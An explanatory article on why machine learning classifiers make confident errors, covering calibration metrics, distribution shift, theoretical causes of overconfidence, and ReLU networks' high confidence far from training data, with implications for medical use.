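# Why machine learning classifiers make confident errors, and what this means for high-stakes use

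## What is a confident error, and how is it measured?

A machine learning classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might classify an email as spam or not spam, or a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia or not. A training algorithm sets the program's internal numbers, rather than a person writing rules by hand. It goes through many examples labeled with the correct answer and adjusts the numbers until the program's output mostly matches the labels. Most classifiers also assign a probability to each answer, called its confidence. A confident error is a wrong answer with high confidence.

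*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier trained on photographs in which the cats happen to have light fur and the dogs happen to have dark fur. When the classifier is shown a white dog, it labels the dog a cat with high confidence. The paper calls such mistakes "unknown unknowns" and calls wrong answers with low confidence "known unknowns".

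When a classifier makes a mistake with low confidence, the low score at least warns users that the prediction may be wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) says an automated diagnosis system should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. This is sensible, but it means that a confident misdiagnosis never reaches the doctor. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) makes the same point about the consequences of errors, noting that people take the fewest precautions with the highest-confidence predictions.

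### From raw scores to a probability

Just before it answers, a neural network classifier has one raw score for each category. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

probability of a category = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all categories

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Suppose the classifier produces logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for rabbit when shown the white dog. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 1.0, which sum to 156.8, so the probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The classifier's answer is "cat", with a confidence of 94.6%.

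Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 100 to all three changes nothing, while each extra point between cat and dog multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. If the logits double, to 10, 4 and 0, the answer is still "cat" but the confidence rises to 99.7%. Two networks can therefore give the same answers with very different confidence. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the logits by one number, which adjusts the confidence without changing the answers. The formula also has no option for "none of these", so a photograph of a teapot still gets probabilities for cat, dog and rabbit that add up to 100%.

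The percentage that software reports is not always a probability. In September 2023, police arrested a man at a casino in Reno, Nevada, after face recognition software indicated a "100% match" with somebody the casino had barred, according to Our Town Reno's article *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino Arrest*. A match score like this usually measures how similar the software rates two faces. It need not be the probability that they belong to the same person, and a reader who assumes it is misreads the score, however accurate the software is.

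### Calibration

Was 94.6% too high for the white dog? One photograph cannot settle that. The answer was wrong, but about one in twenty of the answers that deserve 95% will be wrong too. The question only makes sense for a large group of answers, and the property to look for is calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right. Of 100 predictions at 80%, as Guo and colleagues put it, 80 should be correct. Formally, a model has perfect calibration if

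P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where the vertical bar means "given that". The probability on the left runs over some population of inputs and labels, so calibration belongs to a model and a population together. A model can have it at one hospital and lack it at the next, which is why Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, ask for it in each setting separately.

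This definition covers only the answer the model gives. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), Lane describes two stricter versions. Class-wise calibration requires the probability of each category to match how often that category occurs, and full multiclass calibration requires this of the whole list of probabilities at once. They matter when the dangerous category is an unlikely one. For example, a skin lesion model that predicts "benign" at 90% and is right 90% of the time meets the basic definition, even if it gives melanoma a 2% probability in those cases when the true rate is 8%.

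Real data rarely contain many answers with exactly the same confidence. Analysts therefore sort answers into groups of similar confidence, usually ten to twenty of them, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

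Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Users who care more about the worst group than the average can use the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, here 0.20.

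ECE ignores the direction of the gaps. In the example, the average confidence is 75% and 65% of the answers are right, so the model is overconfident by ten percentage points. If 80 of the 100 answers in the second group were right instead, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the model would not be overconfident overall. But ECE would rise to 0.20, because the model would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

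The same cancelling can happen inside a group, where ECE misses it. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) describes a hypothetical group in which half the cases get a probability of 0.35 and half get 0.65, but the correct probability for all of them is 0.5. The average prediction is 0.5, so the ECE is zero, although every prediction is off by 0.15. The analyst chooses the borders between groups, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes a warning that this freedom allows people "to fudge results", on purpose or not. Lane adds that a model's ECE tends to fall as the test set grows, so figures from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

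For high-stakes use, the bigger worry is probably that expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group of answers by its size, so a small group of confident errors barely changes the total. Suppose that 100 answers out of 10,000 have 99% confidence and only 80 of them are right. Their error rate is 20%, twenty times the 1% that their confidence implies, but they add only 0.0019 to the ECE.

### What log loss and the Brier score add

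A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 60% of the patients referred to a clinic for a disease have it, a program that outputs "disease, 60%" for every patient, without reading their records, is right 60% of the time at 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect and its ECE is zero, but it cannot distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Accuracy* that this is possible because calibration constrains confidence only on average, so always reporting the base rate (the overall share of cases with the disease) satisfies it.

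Two older measures catch the trick by scoring every case separately. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability assigned to the true category). Lower is better for both. With two categories, a single answer costs this much:

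| Confidence | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Log loss, if right | Log loss, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Both are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true chance is 70%, the expected Brier score for a report of p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest, and therefore best, at p = 0.7.

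A better program for the clinic might report a 90% chance of disease for half the patients and 30% for the other half, with both figures accurate. Its ECE would be zero, the same as for the program that prints 60% every time without opening a file. But its Brier score would be 0.15 rather than 0.24, and its log loss would be 0.47 rather than 0.67. Strictly proper scores can be written as reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration penalty, which is zero for both programs. Uncertainty depends only on the patients, and for the Brier score it is 0.24 for both programs. The improvement comes from resolution, which measures how far a program separates patients from the base rate. In the Brier score, resolution is 0.09 for the better program and zero for the other.

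The Brier score penalizes a wrong answer by at most 1, so raising the model's confidence in that answer from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the penalty. Log loss, by contrast, has no upper limit, and a model that gives the true category a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty. That seems right when a confident error could kill someone, but real datasets contain wrong labels, and Lane notes that one such case can dominate the average. Both scores also mix calibration with accuracy, so nobody can tell from a poor Brier score alone whether the probabilities are off or the task is hard. It makes sense to report both scores alongside ECE.

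### Expected and excess confident errors

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors, so one such error does not prove that something is wrong with the model. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a million answers at 99% confidence, about 10,000 will be wrong. A model that gets 30,000 wrong is overconfident, with about 20,000 more errors than its confidence implied.

Maurer and Bennette criticized earlier methods of searching for unknown unknowns because they counted every mistake above a confidence threshold, typically 65% when there are two categories. A model that is 65% confident should be wrong on 35 answers in 100, so finding 35 mistakes in 100 such answers shows only that its confidence is accurate. They argue that errors deserve attention when they occur more often than the model's confidence implies.

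Excess and expected errors have different remedies. Excess errors occur because the probabilities are too high, and someone with enough labelled data can lower the probabilities to match the classifier's observed accuracy. Expected errors remain even when the probabilities are accurate. Removing them requires better information about each case, or a second check on answers that already look safe. If a hospital finds 10,000 mistakes among a million answers given at 99% confidence, the classifier is well calibrated at that level, but the hospital may still decide that 10,000 mistakes are too many.

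A model's confidence can match its accuracy overall and still be too high for one kind of case, as with the white dog. Suppose 50,000 of those million answers concern one unusual group of patients, and 8,000 of the 10,000 errors fall there. The model is then right 84% of the time for that group and 99.8% of the time for everybody else, though its confidence is 99% for both. Overall accuracy is still 99%, so the excess errors show up only when someone checks that group separately.

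### Three ways for conditions to change

The formula defines calibration for one population. An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital, one region or one year. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. X denotes the inputs and Y the label. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard types of shift according to which probabilities change.

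In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, while the chance of each label for a given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a hypothetical glucose monitor whose maker trained it on obese younger men but whose users are older men who are not obese. This shift would not harm a model that had learned P(Y | X) correctly for all inputs, but this one had few or no older, thinner men to learn from.

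In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, a disease may be rarer in one place than in another but have the same symptoms in both. Suppose a finding is nine times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the finding has a 90% chance of having it. In a general practice where 5% of patients have the disease, the chance is 32%. A model trained at the clinic that still gives 90% in the general practice will be wrong for 68 of every 100 patients with the finding, instead of 10.

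Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input can have a different label than before. When doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 definition, the criteria changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. The same patient chart could meet one definition but not the other, and a model trained on Sepsis-2 labels would keep applying the old definition.

Real shifts are seldom this pure, and Butler and colleagues consider mixtures more common than not in healthcare. They also object that the types describe how the statistics changed but not why. In their fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution and reweight the data, the usual fix for covariate shift, but this barely helps. It turns out that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for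 the same patient, so the right fix was to calibrate the instruments.

### A small causal graph

To reason about why, researchers draw causal graphs. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change the chances of B, with everything else held fixed. Here is a simplified version of a graph that Butler and colleagues use for lung cancer:

- smoking → lung cancer
- lung cancer → weight loss
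- age → smoking, and age → lung cancer
- screening policy → weight loss

The label to predict is lung cancer. Smoking is a causal feature, an input that influences the outcome. Weight loss is an anti-causal feature, an input that the outcome influences. Age is a confounder, a variable that influences both an input and the outcome. Screening policy stands for the environment. It has an arrow to weight loss because wider screening finds tumours earlier, when patients are less ill and have lost less weight.

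Invented numbers show how that last arrow affects a model. Of 100 people who come for a test, 10 have cancer. Eight of those 10 have lost weight, as have 9 of the other 90. Among the 83 people without weight loss, 2 have cancer, so a model that uses only weight loss can correctly give each of them a 97.6% probability of not having cancer. Then the policy changes, and only 4 of the 10 cancer patients have lost weight. (This example ignores that a wider policy would also change the share of people with cancer.) Now 6 of the 87 people without weight loss have cancer. The model still gives them a 97.6% probability of not having it, but the true figure is 93.1%, so the rate of confident errors in this group has almost tripled.

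The effect of a confounder is harder to see. If the records leave out age, then age is a hidden confounder, and "smoker" partly stands in for "older". The probability that the model learns for smokers then depends on how old the smokers in the training data were. If the model is used in a city where most smokers are young, smokers there will have cancer less often than those in the training data, even though smoking has the same effect on the lungs.

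Knowing whether an input is a cause or an effect of the label is not enough to tell whether it is a good input. *Dive into Deep Learning (2021)*, a textbook, treats label shift as the natural assumption when the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms, and a symptom that looks the same everywhere is a good clue to the disease. Wald and colleagues separate two kinds of effect in their lung cancer example. Signs of illness in a chest X-ray look the same from one hospital to the next, but the marks that technicians put on the image vary because they depend on local habit as well as on the patient. A link between those marks and cancer is a spurious correlation, meaning one that changes with the environment, yet within the hospital that supplied the training data the marks can predict cancer as well as anything in the lungs.

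## Why are classifiers overconfident on familiar data?

A classifier can be overconfident even on data like its training data, such as photographs from the same source or patients from the same hospital. The usual explanation starts with the loss that training minimizes, which for most classifiers is the average log loss, or cross-entropy, on the training examples. Log loss keeps falling as the probability assigned to the right answer approaches 100%, so training can keep raising confidence even after the classifier classifies every training example correctly.

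### How confidence outgrows accuracy

Take two categories, and let the gap be the logit of the true category minus the logit of the other one. The probability of the true category is then 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap)). The last layer of a network computes the logits by multiplying its inputs by a set of numbers called weights, so doubling those weights doubles the gap. For a training example that the network already gets right, this is what happens:

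| Gap | Probability of the true category | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 0.000006 |

The answer is the same in every row, but the loss falls each time.

The weights would stop growing if the model got some training examples wrong. Suppose it gets nine of ten right and all ten gaps have the same size. Larger weights lower the loss a little on each of the nine and raise it a lot on the tenth. The average loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, which gives 90% confidence, matching the accuracy. If the model gets all ten right, larger weights always lower the loss. But it may still get only nine in ten new examples right, in which case 90% would be the correct confidence for them.

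Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent makes a linear classifier's weights grow without limit when the training data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the logits reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends the result to a class of deep networks.

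Real training ends after a finite number of steps, but the weight growth is still visible. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) tracked the last-layer weights of networks trained with cross-entropy and with focal loss, a variant that puts less emphasis on examples the network already classifies confidently. The cross-entropy weights started out smaller but overtook the focal-loss weights between epochs 150 and 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), around the time the networks became miscalibrated. However, larger logits harm calibration only when confidence rises faster than correctness, as *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out.

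### What Guo and colleagues measured in 2017

Research in 2005 found that neural networks were well calibrated. Guo and colleagues later compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer network called a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. The researchers then varied the networks and their training. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher in deeper networks, wider networks, and networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They said they could not claim that these differences caused the higher error.

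The paper's most telling evidence is a single training run in which the ResNet's log loss on test images got worse after epoch 250, while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Continuing to train was therefore the right choice for anyone who cared only about accuracy.

The remedy they recommended was temperature scaling. They set the divisor T, called the temperature, to whatever value gives the lowest log loss on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. With two categories, a logit gap of 3 gives 95% confidence. Dividing by a temperature of 2 leaves a gap of 1.5, which gives 82%, and the answer is the same. A selection of their results:

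| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 20 News (articles by topic) | Deep averaging network | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reuters (articles by topic) | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Dividing the logits by a single number works surprisingly well. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which fits a table of numbers instead of one, but for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 it raised ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small validation set. The success of a single divisor is consistent with the explanation above, under which most of the error comes from logits that are too large by a common factor.

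Temperature scaling changes a classifier's confidence but not its answers. If 180 of 1,000 answers given at 95% confidence are wrong, the same 180 are still wrong after the correction, but at 82% confidence. This removes the excess errors, as defined in the previous section, and the lower confidence may be enough to send those cases to a doctor. With two categories, though, the method moves every answer at 95% to the same new figure, so it cannot separate the 180 wrong answers from the right ones. It also relies on validation data that resemble the cases in use, so a temperature fitted at one hospital can be wrong at another.

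### Overconfidence without memorization

A network with more weights than training examples can memorize them, which could explain its overconfidence. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, tested that explanation on logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. They chose conditions that favored accurate probabilities. A logistic model generated the labels, so logistic regression could represent the correct probabilities, and there were many more examples than weights. The data were not separable, so the best weights were finite.

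Logistic regression was still overconfident. With d weights and n examples, they proved that at every confidence p above 50%,

p − (share of answers that are right) ≈ C × d/n

where C depends on p and is always positive. The proof shows where the excess comes from. Some patterns in any training sample are accidents, and fitting them tilts the estimated weights away from the true ones and changes their overall size. For example, suppose that the true weights have length 1, the estimated weights have length 1.1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95. Putting these invented values into the paper's formula, answers at 90% confidence are right about 87% of the time.

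In simulations with 100 weights, the model was overconfident at every sample size from 400 to 10,000, and most overconfident at 400. It was also overconfident when Bai and colleagues fitted it to 25,000 photographs from five categories of CIFAR-10, a ten-category relative of CIFAR-100. However, when they replaced the logistic curve with a specially built alternative, the classifier was underconfident, but only for predictions between 50% and 51%.

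The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, no penalty on large weights, and a number of weights that grows in proportion to the number of examples. If the number of weights stays fixed while the data grow, classical statistics implies that the classifier is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) shows that logistic regression goes from overconfident to underconfident as the penalty increases. The overconfidence also shrinks as d/n falls, so it should be small for a simple model with plenty of data. Bai and colleagues have shown that overconfidence can occur without memorization, but memorization probably still explains much of the very large gap between confidence and accuracy in deep networks.

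### When minimizing the loss does give calibration

Training on log loss can produce a miscalibrated model even with unlimited data if the model is too rigid, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Many people infer otherwise because log loss is a proper score. The paper's counterexample has one input, x. Half the cases belong to category 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half to category 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true chance of category 1 is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. The curve with the lowest log loss gives about 79% at x = 0.9, where the truth is 50%, and about 83% at x = 1.1, where the truth is 100%. Setting the weight on x to zero would give 50% everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated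 but has a higher log loss.

Their positive result is that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities can lower its expected loss. For example, if answers given at 90% are right 80% of the time, replacing 90% with 80% lowers the loss. They also prove a version for approximate calibration, which considers only relabellings that change smoothly with the probability. Fitting a temperature T checks one simple kind of relabelling. If some T other than 1 lowers the loss on a large enough validation set, the model was miscalibrated.

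A deep network should pass because a few extra layers could carry out any smooth relabelling, so a network trained until no easy gains remain should already include the useful ones. Logistic regression has no layers that could do this. Błasiok and colleagues present this step as a heuristic rather than a theorem. Training removes easy gains in the training loss, but calibration on new cases depends on the test loss. The image classifiers of 2017 fitted small datasets perfectly, so the two losses diverged. They are nearly the same when a model sees a huge dataset only once.

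This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' result. In their setup, logistic regression would learn the true probabilities if it had unlimited data, so its overconfidence comes entirely from having a finite sample.

### Newer networks

By 2021, the claim that modern networks are overconfident was out of date for some newer models. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families. Some of the most accurate, including the Vision Transformer, were also among the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models had somewhat higher calibration error, but size could not explain the differences between families.

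One of their findings casts some doubt on the idea that large datasets improve calibration. They compared versions of one ResNet-based model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. These figures are a weak test, because temperature scaling removes the overall overconfidence that more data should reduce. But Minderer and colleagues saw no consistent effect before scaling either, and they suspect that architecture matters more. Training for longer made the models more accurate but worse calibrated, as was also found in 2017.

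More recent image models can be underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this in three of them, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. For an underconfident model, the fitted temperature is below 1, which enlarges the logits. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they list heavier regularization among the possible causes, meaning penalties and other restraints on fitting the training data too closely. That would be consistent with *LiST* (2026), in which a tight limit on how steeply a network's outputs can change keeps the logits small and makes the network underconfident, while a loose limit leaves it overconfident.

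The networks ranked differently on medical images, so a hospital can't infer a model's calibration from its ImageNet score. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to breast ultrasound, skin, retina and chest X-ray datasets, the smallest with 780 images. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, had the lowest calibration error on all four datasets, whatever their generation. Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin images as on ordinary photographs, but less well on the other three datasets.

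Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a smaller dataset, usually with several passes over the same examples. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, review evidence that models which were well calibrated after a single pass over a large dataset tend to lose that calibration during fine-tuning. They also show that calibration and the ability to separate categories are best at different epochs, so stopping where validation loss is lowest optimizes neither. They recommend choosing the epoch with the best separation and correcting the probabilities afterwards.

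Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked the decline in calibration epoch by epoch. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had its lowest ECE around epoch 60 of 200. After that, accuracy improved only slightly and ECE rose. They saw the same pattern in a Vision Transformer and in Llama3-8B, a language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. They also split the CIFAR-10 images into easy and doubtful ones, based on the network's confidence at epoch 60. With further training, its confidence on the doubtful images rose almost to the level of the easy ones, as expected from the table of gaps.

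Their remedy saves a copy of the early model and penalizes later versions for moving away from its predictions and from how it groups examples. On the harder of their science question sets, the fine-tuned Llama's ECE fell from 17.2% to 3.6%, while its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.9%. Their main comparisons leave out temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number, so it is unclear how much the extra training improves on that simpler method.

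### Which parts of the explanation hold generally

The best predictor of overconfidence on familiar data seems to be how much better a model does on its training examples than on new ones. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022), Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues compared two ways of training networks to tell cars from trucks. When a network saw the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs, its ECE on test images started low, then climbed until it nearly equalled the error rate, because the network was close to 100% confident in every prediction. When each epoch used new images, test ECE stayed at or below 0.05. Both networks were well calibrated on their own training data. Across several architectures, test ECE exceeded training ECE by no more than test error exceeded training error. A network with 2% training error, 10% test error and near-zero training ECE would therefore have a test ECE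 of at most about 0.08.

Carrell and colleagues present this as an experimental pattern with exceptions. The step-shaped example from Błasiok and colleagues shows that a rigid model can be miscalibrated even without such a difference, and something else must explain why networks like ConvNeXt are underconfident. For any classifier trained on log loss, widening the logit gap on an example it already gets right lowers the loss. Whether this leads to overconfidence depends on how often the model sees the same examples and on what limits its weights. The model's size and the year it was designed don't determine this.

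Fine-tuning is probably the main concern for high-stakes use. A hospital that adapts a large pretrained model to a few thousand of its own scans is training a flexible network with repeated passes over a small dataset, the same conditions as in 2017. The hospital should measure calibration after fine-tuning, on scans kept out of training, whatever the developer reported for the original model.

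## Why does confidence stay high when the inputs change?

A hospital can check calibration on its own recent scans, but next year's scans may come from a new machine or a different mix of patients. A classifier's confidence should fall as its inputs become less familiar, but standard training does not ensure this. Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, and the training loss is computed only on the training examples, so the loss does not limit the gaps for other inputs. For one common type of network, the gaps provably grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data.

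### Inputs far from the training data

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

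The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within one region, every ReLU is either on or off, so each logit is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one that extends to infinity and stay there. In that region,

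gap between two logits = α × (difference between their weighted sums at x) + constant

The gap between the top category's score and any other category's score therefore grows in proportion to α, so the top category's softmax probability approaches 100%.

Suppose there are two categories, the constant is zero and the gap between their scores is 1, which gives 73% confidence. Multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, even though the input may now be unlike anything in the training data. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. With a temperature of 2, the input has to be twice as large to reach the same confidence.

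The theorem requires that no two categories have identical weights in the outer region, and Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. A more serious restriction is that the theorem assumes inputs can grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

Hein and colleagues tested the effect on images by multiplying random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and only 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. They then forced the scaled images back into the permitted range of brightness. Across four datasets, at least 98.7% of these images still got more than 95% confidence, so limiting the range of inputs is not enough to prevent the problem.

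Classifiers can also give high confidence to real photographs of the wrong kind, which matters more for a hospital because its classifier is unlikely to receive random noise. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories. Training the network to give each category equal probability on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence, cut the average on house numbers to 26% without reducing accuracy. But the average stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images.

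### Networks that use distance

Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms, one per training example, that shrink rapidly as the input moves away from those examples. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 5 × exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the input to the nearest training example. The confidence is 99.3% at d = 0, 86% at d = 1 and 50.02% at d = 3. Hein and colleagues proved that, in general, the class probabilities of such a network become nearly equal far from the data. They called a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks an important open problem.

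In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) add an extra category for unfamiliar inputs to guarantee that a network won't be arbitrarily confident in its ordinary categories far from the training data. The extra category's logit depends on the squares of the numbers that reach the last layer, while the other logits depend on the numbers themselves. The extra category therefore always has the highest logit when an input is far enough from the training data.

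They also point out that the theorem does not apply to some existing networks. Layer normalization rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size for each input, which keeps the logits bounded. Transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models, usually include a step of this kind. Batch normalization, which is common in older image networks, does not bound the logits in this way because it sets the scale from the training data. However, even bounded logits can be large enough to produce high confidence. A network whose logit gap can never exceed 10 can still be 99.995% confident.

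### Uncertainty methods with the same problem

Real data errors often affect a single input. A blood glucose reading in mg/dL is about 18 times the same reading in mmol/L, so mixing up the units can put one value far outside the training range while the rest of the patient's record looks normal. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a version of the theorem in which only one input grows.

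They also extended the analysis to methods designed to measure uncertainty. These methods run several networks, or several randomly altered versions of one network, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà considered four scores:

- the highest probability that the model gives to any category
- the variance of the probabilities from one network to the next
- the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the categories
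- mutual information, which tries to isolate the uncertainty that comes from disagreement

Each score provably settles at a fixed value as the input grows, so past a certain point, a reading a thousand times too large gets almost the same score as one a hundred times too large.

The fixed value can be high or low. Suppose five networks all approach 100% confidence as the glucose reading grows. If all five choose "diabetes", their average also approaches 100%. If three choose "diabetes" and two choose "no diabetes", the average for "diabetes" approaches 60%, low enough to raise an alarm. Running several networks therefore helps only where they disagree. In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments, a set of networks trained to differ from one another had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty.

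Those experiments used only a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. The theorem holds only if every input affects every logit in the outer region, a condition that can fail where the border between two categories runs parallel to the growing input. It does not cover yes/no inputs, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many newer networks use.

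### Why confidence still works moderately well

In practice, confidence works fairly well for spotting unfamiliar inputs, though it would be useless for this if these theorems described typical inputs. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) explain why it works in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing would score 50%, while ordinary softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99%, depending on the data and the network. Methods designed for the task typically add only 1 to 5 points.

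Their main explanation is that a deep network's last layers respond to the features that separate the training categories. An unfamiliar image usually has few of those features, or has them in odd combinations, so the numbers that reach the last layer are small. This keeps the logits close together and the confidence low. Multiplying a training image's pixel values by ten also makes it unfamiliar, but in an unusual way, because it keeps all the right features and strengthens them.

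The arrangement of the categories in the last layer matters too. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. With normal training, which spreads the categories out evenly, the AUROC for telling clothing from digits was 98.6%. When they fixed the last layer in uneven arrangements and trained only the rest, the AUROC fell to between 69% and 74%, although accuracy on the digits stayed above 99%.

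Pearce and colleagues then investigated the remaining failures. Networks trained from scratch on five image datasets had an average AUROC of 88.4%, 11.6 points short of perfect. They attribute 4.2 of those points to extrapolation, where an unfamiliar image lands in a region of even higher confidence than the training images, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. They attribute the other 7.4 to overlap, where an unfamiliar image produces the same last-layer numbers as a familiar one. The overlap figure is the error that remained after they applied a better score to the same layer, so it depends on how good that score was. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, overlap almost disappeared and the average AUROC was 99.5%.

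A classifier with a good AUROC can still be too confident on unfamiliar inputs for a threshold to reject most of them. Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85% for the CIFAR-10 network on the house numbers, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the network's ordinary test images would also accept 78% of the house numbers. Pearce and colleagues stress that their results do not concern calibration, and that their unfamiliar images came from unrelated datasets. A hospital is more likely to receive a scan from a different scanner than an unrelated image such as a picture of trousers, and the scan is probably harder to recognize as unfamiliar.

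### Correcting for a new base rate

Label shift, where only the frequency of a disease changes, is easier to deal with. If someone knows the new base rate, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

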